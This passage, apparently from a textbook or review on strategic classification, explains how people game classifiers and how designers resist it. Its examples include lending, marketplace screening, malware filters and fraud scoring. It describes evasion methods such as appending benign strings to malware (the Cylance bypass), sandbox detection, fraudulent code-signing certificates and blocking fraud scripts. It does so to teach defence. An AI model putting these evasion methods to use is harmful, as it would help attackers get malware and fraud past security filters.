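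In the complex weeks, the experiment compared two types of rule. The standard rule used LASSO on people's natural behaviour. The robust rule used the estimated manipulation costs to choose the weights that would predict best after people had responded. Some people learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn for different amounts of calling and texting.

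The table shows the two rules for income. The second column is the estimated change in weekly behaviour for each cent of reward per action.

| Behaviour | Response to 1 cent | Standard rule (cents each) | Robust rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 27 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 2 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

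Texts are very easy to manipulate, and the robust rule cut the penalty for sending them by nearly three-quarters. It kept most of the reward for calls, which cost more to make. People at the 90th percentile also found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so the lender in the earlier example would have faced the same kind of noise here.

Across all eight characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received was as follows (the figures are root mean squared errors):

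| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its errors 23% larger. Moving from the hidden standard rule to the disclosed robust rule would have made errors only 9.3% larger. With both rules disclosed, the robust rule's errors were 11% smaller than the standard rule's, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021).

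For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 19 cents, or 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Gaming also had little accuracy to reduce, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income and lowered the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the average. A lender would have less reason to guess three of the other seven characteristics, which were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week. The pooled result is good evidence that anticipating gaming can help, but it doesn't show how much a real lender would gain.

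Björkegren and colleagues simulated a simpler defence, which was to drop the most manipulable behaviours. This discarded useful information and did worse than the robust rule. In extreme cases, no remaining behaviour predicted anything well enough to use.

### If the designer has the costs wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the designer needs to know how much money or effort gaming takes, which designers rarely do. The approach also assumes that people respond to the rule in the way that serves them best, but they often misjudge what a rule rewards.

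Small errors in estimating costs may do little damage. If the marketplace believes that a point costs $1 when it costs ordinary sellers $0.80, those sellers can move 12.5 points instead of 10. At a threshold of 70, those who start between 57.5 and 60 get in by mistake. Björkegren and colleagues tried much larger errors in an earlier simulation with three signals. With the true costs, the robust rule's squared error was 1.9. When they doubled the costs and ignored how changing one signal affects the cost of changing another, it rose to 10.8. An ordinary regression that didn't anticipate gaming had an error of 3,961. The researchers chose the example to show how badly ordinary regression can fail, so the size of the gap means little, but a rough idea of the costs was far better than none.

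A method of gaming that the rule's designers overlook is more dangerous. If someone finds a way to buy points for 5 cents each, a seller can add 200 points to a score and every applicant passes. In Kenya, the researchers tried to prepare for this by asking focus groups for the most effective ways to change each behaviour, then discussing these methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers. Still, participants faced a given rule for only a week at a time, and a borrower can study a lender for months.

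Measuring costs by experiment takes time and money, so the researchers also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) calculate how rules based on the survey would have performed. For income, these rules achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs produced. For intelligence, the other characteristic they checked, the survey produced no improvement, but the measured costs made almost no difference either.

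People's responses in the Kenyan data were also far from those in the model. When the formula was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. For instance, people who wanted to look rich tended to send more texts, which lowered their payment. When the researchers disclosed the formula, about three-quarters of the changes went in the rewarded direction, though few were statistically significant.

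The model therefore overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting a typical error of $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The closer prediction makes sense because the robust rule gave people less reason to change their behaviour, so the prediction depended less on estimating that change correctly. A designer who overestimates how well people game will give up some accuracy, but in this experiment the robust rule did no worse than the standard one even when people didn't know the formula.

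### Adding a second check

The rules so far make one decision from one set of signals. A filter can also abstain on a doubtful item, sending it for a closer look instead of passing or blocking it.

In the marketplace, suppose that sellers who score below 60 are rejected and a member of staff checks everyone from 60 to 100. The check never rejects a reliable seller and catches 80% of the unreliable ones. Reliable sellers no longer need to raise their scores. An unreliable seller who reaches 60 has only a 20% chance of passing, so getting there is worth $2 to him instead of $10. An ordinary seller will then move 2 points and an opponent 8. As a result, 26 unreliable sellers reach the band and about 5 of them pass, compared with 30 at a simple threshold of 70. The check reduces mistakes partly by catching unreliable sellers, but mostly by making it less worthwhile to try. Staff have to make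 426 manual checks, and the benefit would shrink if they relied on the same signals that opponents had already gamed.

However, checks made in sequence can be weaker than the same checks made at once. Suppose the marketplace asks a seller for proof of $1,000 in the bank and, a week later, for proof of $1,000 worth of stock. A seller with $1,000 can show his bank balance and then spend the money on stock. If the marketplace asked for both at the same time, he would need $2,000. A designer who uses stages should check whether an opponent can reuse the resources that got him through one stage to pass the next.

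### When no opponent deserves to pass

Much of this theory is about people like students and borrowers, some of whom deserve to pass. Hardt and colleagues reject the older view of classification as a zero-sum game because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits her. Scammers are different, since a scammer's item is harmful whatever score it gets.

In the marketplace, the shifted threshold of 70 works for screening ordinary sellers because those who start below 60 are unreliable and those who start above it are reliable. A scammer's starting score doesn't show whether he is reliable. If he buys an old account with a score of 65, he needs only five more points, which cost him $1.25, and the model would classify him as a seller who deserves to pass.

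A designer also cannot easily measure how hard it is for a scammer to manipulate the signals, since a scammer is unlikely to install a research app and complete weekly challenges. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news story about a man who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Measuring how hard manipulation is for ordinary borrowers, who each rely on one phone for daily life, would have been a poor way to estimate how hard it was for him.

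To deter adversaries from gaming a filter, the designer has to set the rule so that even the cheapest way to pass costs more than they would gain. On Solana, the estimated profit from a typical scam token would cover the network fees for about 400,000 transactions, so a filter that counted transactions would have to require at least that many. But more than half of the legitimate tokens in Chen and colleagues' comparison had fewer than 400,000 transactions with exchanges and similar services, so a filter that required that many of those transactions would block them.

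## Choosing signals that are costly to fake

A designer who can't rely on transaction counts can look for signals that are much harder for opponents to produce than for honest people. In 2019, the antivirus company Cylance's filter failed badly because it relied on signals that opponents could fake with almost no effort.

### Malware with a game's strings

Cylance's product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that the product would accept known malware if someone appended strings (short pieces of text) from a popular game. The malicious code still worked.

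According to Skylight's summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the bypass worked with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek reports a success rate of over 83%. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. According to the note, an attacker would need little effort even at the 50% rate.

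This was a good-word attack on a malware filter. Skylight found that the filter relied heavily on strings and was strongly biased towards this game. The researchers suspected that Cylance had given the game special treatment because it was popular. If so, a weight meant to stop the filter from blocking the game also let malware through.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's parent company, replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component in certain circumstances. It changed the software to look for manipulated signals and keep them out of the score, updated the model to detect when certain signals carried too much weight, and removed the signals that were easiest to tamper with.

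The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings but thought that the remaining signals "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether program files are harder to manipulate. Two months later, BlackBerry (2019) announced that the testing company SE Labs had modified common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the updated product detected every sample. BlackBerry commissioned the test and didn't give the number of samples in its announcement. This is good evidence that the patch worked against known tricks, but new ones might still succeed.

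### Removing the good words

Skylight's strings worked because the filter let signs of honesty cancel signs of harm. A monotone classifier doesn't allow this. Take a toy malware filter in which, unlike in the toy spam filter, a higher score means more harmful:

harm score = 4 × encrypts files + 3 × hides its code + 2 × runs at start-up − 1 × familiar strings

The filter blocks any program that scores 4 or more. To make it monotone, we delete the negative term.

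| Program | Encrypts files | Hides its code | Runs at start-up | Familiar strings | Original score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The same ransomware, padded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Password stealer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest backup program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Adding four familiar strings gets the ransomware past the original filter, but the monotone filter blocks it however many are added. The monotone filter also blocks the legitimate backup program, because it can no longer lower a program's score for looking like ordinary software. Raising the threshold to 7 would let the backup program through, but also the password stealer. A monotone filter therefore tends to catch less malware at the same rate of false positives.

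A detection filter needs to ignore only the signs of honesty that adversaries can add. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) considered in which direction an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of signals. Anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from Microsoft. The researchers therefore counted the absence of a trusted signature as a sign of harm, which has the same effect as giving credit for having one.

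Incer and colleagues dropped five categories of signals, including the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can simply move to another server. They also used a single signal for all packers, which are tools that malware often uses to hide a program's contents. If the filter had a separate signal for each packer, an attacker could turn one off by switching to another.

### What monotone filters miss

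Incer and colleagues tested their monotone filter on programs submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained it on 500,000 earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. On average it caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary filter caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It could come from the monotonicity constraint, from the monotone filter having only about half as many signals, or both.

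A combined filter, which blocks a program if either the monotone or the ordinary filter does, recovered most of the loss, catching 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The monotone filter caught 56%, and attackers could not have hidden those programs by adding content. The ordinary filter caught the other 17%, which an attacker could still disguise.

Microsoft, citing this research, added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It runs them alongside ordinary models because monotone models detect less malware overall. Microsoft reports that one of its monotone models blocks malware that no other model would have blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The company doesn't give a false positive rate for that model, so readers can't compare this benefit with how often the model blocks harmless files.

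More recent work tries to avoid the loss of accuracy. An ordinary linear filter adds up the harm values of an app's properties. If one property has a value of 4 and two others have −1 each, the total is 2, and adding ten more harmless properties at −1 each lowers it to −8. A filter that used only the largest value would give 4 in both cases. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) applies this principle in an Android malware filter, which turns each property of an app into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and feeds these to a monotone final stage.

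The filter can also read properties that were not in its training data, which matters because in the researchers' collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, 85% of the distinct properties in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Herzog and colleagues report that none of five types of attack got past the filter and that it matched the best existing filters on unmodified apps. All five worked by adding content. The researchers excluded attacks that remove or obscure content, although they acknowledge such attacks are feasible.

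*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to logs of what a program does while it runs, so each new line in the log can only raise the harm score.

### Proportions, replacements and hiding

The way a filter calculates its signals can undo its protection. If 10 of a program's 100 strings are suspicious, an attacker can cut the proportion from 10% to 5% by adding 100 harmless strings, but the number of suspicious strings stays at 10. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore advise against proportions and histograms. They also prove that any filter that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone filter on suitably transformed signals. The intuition is that if none of those changes can turn a "block" into a "pass", the decision is itself a signal that the attacker can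 only change from "pass" to "block". The proof doesn't help a designer find useful signals of this kind.

An attacker can also replace suspicious content. Windows programs can often do the same thing by calling different functions, and swapping one function for another lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second. Gimenez and colleagues suggest counting such functions together, as Incer and colleagues did with packers. Gimenez and colleagues' software learns these groups from example attacks, so it isn't guaranteed to handle replacements missing from those examples.

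Removing content altogether is harder. Taking out an imported function usually requires the program's source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. Ransomware also has to read and write files to work. An attacker facing a monotone filter therefore often has to change the parts of the program that make him money.

The adversary may be able to hide those parts instead. Incer and colleagues got several of their signals, including file operations, by running each program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is running in a sandbox. If it does nothing harmful there, the filter gets no record of its harmful file operations.

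Attackers can get even a valid signature by fraud. According to Microsoft, some have impersonated registered businesses to get trusted certificates from certificate authorities. Incer and colleagues guarded against this by trusting only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft's monotone models don't use certificates at all.

### Signals that depend on other people

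Some signals are hard to fake because other people control them. The owner of a social media account decides how many friend requests to send, but not how many their friends send. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) therefore scores an account on more than 20,000 signals, all taken from the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, *Deep Entity Classification*, 2021).

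DEC usually looks two steps out from the account, for example at friends and friends of friends. It takes up to 50 connected items of each kind and calculates statistics such as the average age of the friends' accounts. These statistics are hard to manipulate. If a spammer has 50 friends whose accounts are all a year old, he would have to replace 20 of them with six-year-old accounts to raise the average to three years.

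The filter uses none of the account's own properties. In an experimental version, whether a user had posted a link became the dominant signal, because spammers post links much more often than other people. That version classified almost everyone who posted a link as abusive. Spammers could also have evaded detection easily by putting the link in a picture.

Hand-labelled accounts are scarce, so Facebook trains DEC in two stages. A neural network first learns from about 30 million accounts that simpler rules have labelled as abusive, and from many more that they haven't. It reduces the 20,000 signals to a few dozen numbers. A second model then uses those numbers to learn from 240,000 hand-labelled accounts.

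Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 60,000 hand-labelled accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At a threshold where 95% of the accounts DEC blocked were abusive, it caught half of the abusive accounts. A filter based on about 100 behavioural signals from the accounts themselves could not reach 95% at any threshold. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of connections, because DEC also had far more signals and training labels.

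During a month of regular use, at least 97% of the accounts DEC identified were abusive. Abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC, so DEC reduced it by 27%. They got this estimate by adding the accounts DEC removed to those that remained, which assumes that the removed accounts would otherwise have stayed and that their owners did not replace them.

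Opponents had adapted to some earlier Facebook filters within hours, but Xu and colleagues saw no sign of this with DEC. Facebook had people label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, which is the right kind of audit for finding abusive accounts that got through. However, all these results come from Facebook, and one month is a short time for opponents to work out a filter with 20,000 signals.

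An opponent could create a large group of fake accounts and connect them to one another. Xu and colleagues argue that a group with no links to real users looks suspiciously isolated, while links to real users bring data from real accounts into the group's scores. Friend requests to strangers also produce many rejections, which other filters can detect. The argument depends on how hard it is to create accounts and to get real users to accept them. A scammer may control every account that holds a Solana token, so the number of holders doesn't reliably show that other people hold it.

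An innocent person's score also gets worse if abusive accounts persuade her to accept their friend requests. Xu and colleagues think it would take many such connections to cause a wrong decision, and Facebook lets people ask for a human review.

### Causes and mere correlates

A signal may also be worth using if people can change it only by changing the property it stands for. Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay. A borrower who raises her income improves her ability to repay, because income is a cause of repayment. If she instead has her post delivered to an expensive street, she is gaming the signal, because the address doesn't make her more likely to repay, even if it correlates with repayment.

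Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) show that a designer who wants to encourage improvement has to work out which signals cause the outcome. Suppose a method could find a rule that made borrowers more likely to repay whenever such a rule existed. We could run it once assuming that borrowers can change only their incomes, and again assuming that they can change only their addresses. Its success or failure in each case would show whether that signal affects repayment. Finding such rules is therefore at least as hard as finding causes, which usually requires an experiment. To learn whether making phone calls helps people repay, for example, a lender could pay a random half of its borrowers to make more calls and compare repayment rates.

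Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask when a filter should use only causal signals. In their model, a hidden factor affects both the outcome and a correlate. Suppose that a borrower repays if

income + 10 × family help ≥ 40

where income is in thousands of dollars and family help is 1 or 0. The lender can't observe family help, but before anyone games the rule, exactly those people who have it live on expensive streets.

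A rule that gives 10 points for the address then makes no mistakes. Once borrowers know about it, someone with an income of 35 and no family help can rent a mailbox on the right street, get the loan and default. A rule that uses only income and requires at least 40 starts out worse, because it rejects people with incomes between 30 and 40 whose families would help them. But if everyone can raise their income by up to 10 to get a loan, all of these people reach 40 and can repay without help. Those below 30 can't reach 40 and would have defaulted anyway, so the rule now makes no mistakes. It still makes none if people can raise their incomes by 20.

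Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result under two main conditions. The hidden factor must decide the outcome only within a limited range, here incomes from 30 to 40, and people must be willing and able to make the effort to leave that range. If borrowers could raise their incomes by only 5, the rule would still reject some who would have repaid, and the address might be worth using despite the gaming.

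If chance affects the outcome at every income, no rule can avoid all mistakes. The researchers therefore measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast more the more confidently wrong it is. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1% has an error of 6.9. They prove that the average error of the best causal rule has an upper limit however people respond, while the error of a rule that also uses correlates may have none. The limit applies to the worst case, so a causal rule doesn't always make fewer mistakes. The limit may also be high if the hidden factor matters a lot.

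In their simulations, the best rule's weight on the correlate fell to zero as people became able to change more. When people later made more effort than the designer had expected, only the rule restricted to causal signals stayed accurate. These simulations had only two signals and a known cause, though the researchers also ran one with some real data.

The results also qualify the conclusion that stricter rules burden the people they apply to. A borrower who defaults may lose her home, so she can gain from a rule that gets her to raise her income instead of faking an address. Scammers profit from the harm itself, so they have no such reason to welcome a stricter rule. A causal signal, such as money leaving the pool in a rug pull, can still work against them, but only by making them give up the scam.

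### Signals that an opponent withholds

A filter with good signals can still fail if opponents can stop it from collecting them. Online shops often detect fraud with scripts that run in the customer's browser and report on the device. Frank on Fraud's *Uh Oh. Fraudsters Find Ways To Exploit Your Fraud Scores* quotes Nate Kharrl, founder of the fraud-prevention company Spec, who says fraudsters identify and block these scripts. The filter then has less evidence against an order, so the order looks safer. Kharrl sells a competing product and gives no measurements of how often this happens. But the method takes little skill, since ordinary privacy tools also block scripts.

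Because of those tools, a shop can't simply refuse orders with missing data. Kharrl estimates that 20% to 30% of online traffic doesn't run the scripts. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders, 100 of them fraudulent. If 75 of the fraudsters and a quarter of the 9,900 honest customers block the scripts, 2,550 orders arrive without device data. The missing data triple the odds of fraud, but 97% of these orders come from honest customers.

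Suppose also that the device data add between 0 and 10 points to an order's risk score, typically 9 for a fraudster and 1 for an honest customer. The shop has several ways to score an order without them:

- It can add nothing, which saves the fraudster 9 points.
- It can add the true average for orders with missing data, about 1.2 points. This is accurate for the group, but a fraudster still saves nearly 8 points by blocking the script.
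- It can add 9 points, so a fraudster gains nothing. This also adds 8 undeserved points to the scores of 2,475 honest customers.

No single number is both fair to honest customers and useless to fraudsters. The shop could ask for other evidence, such as confirmation from the customer's bank. People who value their privacy would then face an extra step rather than a refusal.

Packers hide a program's contents from a filter. Incer and colleagues' monotone filter counts the use of any packer as a sign of harm, and in one test this was its second most frequently used signal. DEC calculates how often a given piece of information is missing among an account's connections. The account's owner has less control over this than over what they leave blank themselves.

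Frank on Fraud also mentions merchants who find that more of their fraudulent orders score 1 or 2 points below the threshold for refusal. These reports are only anecdotes, but they fit Dalvi and colleagues' model, in which opponents who know the filter well would score just below the threshold.

### When costly signals run out

Few signals are hard to fake. Gimenez and colleagues found only 40 that an attacker without the source code would struggle to change in his favour, while a standard set for Windows malware contains several thousand signals. A designer who uses only signals that are hard to fake may have too little evidence to separate honest items from harmful ones.

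Many of the best signals also take time to appear. An account has to make friends before DEC can get much information from them, and Xu and colleagues admit that their filter is less effective for accounts with few connections or little activity. The typical confirmed scam token on Solana lasted only minutes, so a signal that takes a week to develop would come too late. A filter could block every token until it had a week of history, but that would also delay legitimate tokens.

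Honest newcomers bear most of this burden. The signal that Incer and colleagues' monotone filter used most often was a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how many other computers had run the program. Malware writers can't easily fake that, but a new legitimate program has no reputation either. Facebook reduces the problem by checking new accounts more often than established ones. A filter that can check again later needs less evidence at the start, provided that an opponent can't do much harm in the meantime.

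The cost of faking a signal also changes. If a scam token earns about $100, in line with the estimate for Solana, and a convincing website costs $300, a filter that requires a website would keep most scammers out. If software that generates text and images cuts the cost to $5, the same requirement would stop almost none of them. Such software could also make connections easier to fake, since a fake account with realistic photographs and messages may persuade more real people to accept it as a friend. Facebook published its DEC results in 2021, before these tools were widely available.

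Software can't generate three years of account history, but an opponent can buy an account that already has it. Faking an account's age therefore costs whatever such accounts sell for, regardless of how long they took to build up.

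## What secrecy, randomness and retraining can add

An opponent who can buy an old account still has to find out that the filter scores account age. Designers can make this harder by keeping the rule secret, randomizing some decisions or changing the rule often. These measures can hide which signals are worth faking, or make that knowledge go out of date sooner, but they don't make the signals themselves harder to fake.

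### What secrecy buys

Secrecy makes a filter harder to game. In the Kenyan experiment, errors were larger when people knew the formula, and Lowd and Meek's spammer needed far more words when he could only guess. Manheim (2018) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that a secret measure may even lead people to pursue the goal itself, if they understand what the designer wants. For example, students who don't know which questions will be on an exam have to study the whole course.

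Secrecy mainly delays gaming. If an opponent takes 10 days to learn a filter and the designer replaces it every 30, the opponent can game it for 20 of every 30 days. If the designer replaces it every 10 days, the opponent never gets to use what he has learned, as long as the new filter differs enough for the old tricks to fail. Manheim expects secrecy to wear off as people see who gets rewarded, and insiders may have reasons to talk. He therefore thinks secret measures work best if they are used once and then changed, like exam questions.

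### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, which the army can easily change. The best argument for applying his principle to filters is that a designer who relies on secrecy has little reason to find out how the filter would perform without it, and may not know when the secret is out. Cylance and Proofpoint did not publish their models, but outsiders learned enough about both to look for ways around them.

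Hardt and colleagues also reject secrecy as a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a filter's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of campaigners who asked the public to donate their credit data to help reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. Each verdict can reveal a little about a filter's weights, whereas a good cipher can encrypt millions of messages without revealing its key. An ordinary filter also has no separate key that the designer can replace while leaving everything else in place. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish anything, so a designer can choose signals as if the opponent knew them all and still keep the weights private.

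### When honest people have to guess

Secrecy also affects honest people, who may need to know the rule to pass. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the share of wrong decisions when people have to guess the rule, minus the share when they know it.

In the marketplace example, ordinary sellers could raise their scores by up to 10 points, so a published threshold of 70 let in exactly the reliable ones, those who start at 60 or above. Now suppose the marketplace hides the threshold and sellers estimate it from other people's results.

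| Threshold sellers believe in | What they do | Reliable sellers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | Those between 60 and 70 move up to 70 | 0 |
| 69 | Those between 59 and 69 stop at 69, and those just above 69 stay put | 100 |
| 71 | Those between 60 and 61 give up, and the rest move up to 71 | 10 |

Only 10 of the 1,000 sellers start between 69 and 70, where the true rule and the imagined one give different results. But gaming moves many others into that gap, so an estimate that is one point too low gets 100 reliable sellers blocked. Ghalme and colleagues call the people for whom the decision changes the "enlargement set".

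Hiding a rule increases its errors if doing so changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 12%. Corrections can account for at most 5% of people, so at least 7% get new mistakes and the total number of errors rises.

Hiding a rule can also reduce errors. If the marketplace had naively set its threshold at 60 and published it, 100 unreliable sellers would have raised their scores to 60 and passed. If it had hidden the threshold and those sellers had guessed 59, they would all have failed. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, everyone in the enlargement set passes if the rule is published and fails if it is hidden. Secrecy therefore reduces errors if most of these people are unreliable and increases them if most are reliable. It should suit a spam filter better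 than a lender, since few honest senders adjust their emails to get past a filter.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who each learned the lender's rule from a limited number of examples. With few examples, hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples per applicant, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. One simulated borrower would have been approved if she had changed nothing. All but one of her contacts on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused too.

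The labels in this experiment were the site's own risk scores, not actual repayments, and no real person tried to game the rule. The lender also chose its rule assuming that applicants would know it. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about a hidden rule would do better, but hiding the rule makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who hides only the current rule. People know the earlier rules, as college applicants may know last year's cutoff, and respond to a weighted average of them. Each round further back multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. At that value, a new rule has to be in use for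 seven rounds before it makes up half of what people respond to. Until then, the designer mostly sees reactions to rules it has dropped.

In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same signals. Blocked applicants who know the rule stay where they are, so the designer sees their natural signals, but those who are guessing may move anyway, and then the designer can't tell where they started. These results concern worst cases in which a perfect rule exists and the designer doesn't randomise. They don't cover an opponent who has never seen any of the filter's rules.

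### Deciding by lottery

A random rule can remove the motive for gaming. Braverman and Garg (2020) show this with an example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, restated here for a marketplace. Half of the applicants are reliable and have a business address. The other half are unreliable and have no address, but can fake one for $5. Passing the filter is worth $10.

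If the marketplace requires an address, everyone will have one, and half of its decisions will be wrong. It does no better by passing or blocking everyone. Suppose instead that it passes everyone with an address and half of those without, chosen by lottery. Faking an address now raises an applicant's chance of passing from 50% to 100%, which is worth $5, the same as the fake costs. In the model, people fake an address only if they gain by it, so nobody does, and 75% of decisions are correct.

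The same method can replace a threshold. With the original sellers, the marketplace could raise the chance of passing steadily from 0% at a score of 55 to 100% at 65. An extra point would then cost $1 and be worth at most $1, so nobody would game the score. This lottery would make about 25 mistakes per 1,000 sellers. The published threshold of 70 makes none, but reliable sellers spend $500 in total to reach it. If each mistake is as bad as losing $10, the lottery is better. Braverman and Garg prove that when the cost to reliable people counts in this way, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change a signal.

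A random rule is never worse than a fixed one if the designer chooses it well, as Geary and Gouk (2025) show in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. But the designer has to stick to it. Once applications are in and nobody has faked an address, the marketplace could get every decision right by blocking everyone without an address. Applicants who expect this will fake addresses. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, the designer faces this temptation whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest making the signal less precise instead, because the designer can't later use details it never collected.

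It also matters whether people know the result of the draw before they act. In the address example, the draw has to stay hidden, because applicants who learned that today's rule required an address would fake one, and accuracy would fall back to 50%. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, recommend revealing the draw when the designer is still learning. They cite an earlier proof that with a hidden draw, the designer's excess mistakes over the best fixed rule can keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants. With a revealed draw, they can grow more slowly. The two results don't conflict, because Braverman and Garg assume a designer who already knows the population and its costs.

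One of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms occasionally uses a rule that passes everyone, so applicants have no reason to change their signals and the designer can see the natural ones. With 1,000 candidate rules and 100,000 applicants, it would do this for about 1 applicant in 120. But randomness improves the guarantee on mistakes only over fairly short sequences of applicants. Hutton and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists and the sequence is long enough, random methods can't beat the known lower limit on mistakes for methods without randomness.

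### Ten tries at a lottery

All of these models give each applicant one attempt. Suppose a filter passes a certain kind of scam 20% of the time, and a scammer makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 89%. To keep his overall chance at 20%, the filter would have to pass only about 2.2% of individual attempts.

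Whether an adversary keeps trying depends on the cost of each attempt. If passing the filter is worth $10 to him, an attempt with a 20% chance of passing is worth $2. If each attempt costs $3, he loses money on average, however often he tries. If each costs one cent, he can continue until he passes, which takes five attempts and five cents on average.

The designer can stop simple repeats by computing the random draw from a secret key and the account's identity, so that the same account always gets the same result. The scammer then needs a new account for each draw, so the protection depends on what accounts cost. The secret key is much like Kerckhoffs's key, and the designer can change it without retraining anything.

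Manheim describes a related method in which the designer sets some of the weights only after people have acted. Drawing these weights at random, by a procedure announced beforehand, prevents the designer from choosing them to favour someone. He warns that people may see randomness and late decisions as unfair, and that late decisions delay the feedback honest people need. Braverman and Garg add that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical signals.

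### Retraining as a repeated game

Retraining lets a filter detect new tricks, but opponents then adapt to the new filter, and the two sides can end up in a cycle, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. In their model, a designer repeatedly releases a rule, collects the data that people produce in response, and fits the next rule to those data. A rule is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same rule. It is optimal if no other rule has a lower error when each is scored on the data it produces. A stable rule may not be optimal, because a different rule might produce data that are easier to predict.

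In Frankel and Kartik's lending model, retraining leads to a stable weight of about 0.68, which is higher than the optimal weight of about 0.59. If the lender starts with a weight of 1, borrowers game heavily, and retraining on the resulting data gives 0.5. At 0.5 they game less, and retraining gives 0.8. The next weights are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, with smaller and smaller swings around 0.68.

Retraining may also never settle on one weight. If the ease of gaming differs much more between borrowers, with a variance of 9 instead of 1, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87 the squared error is 5.2, far worse than the 1 that the lender would get by ignoring the signal. At 0.13 the error is 0.76, still higher than the 0.56 that the best fixed weight, about 0.33, would give.

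Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure is suitably curved and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the rule. They also show that, under these conditions, stable rules are close to optimal ones. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a penalty to each round so that retraining can settle on the optimal rule rather than one that is only stable.

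Opponents can easily break the theory's conditions. If a thousand scammers use the same software, one update to that software changes all of their items at once, even if the filter has changed only slightly. The theory also assumes that a given rule always produces the same behaviour, but an opponent who has learned from earlier rounds may respond differently to the same rule.

Delayed labels make retraining even less effective. If it takes 30 days to find out which items were harmful, and opponents change tactics every 10 days, each new filter learns from tactics they have already abandoned. Retraining more often doesn't help until new labels arrive.

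### Limiting and detecting test queries

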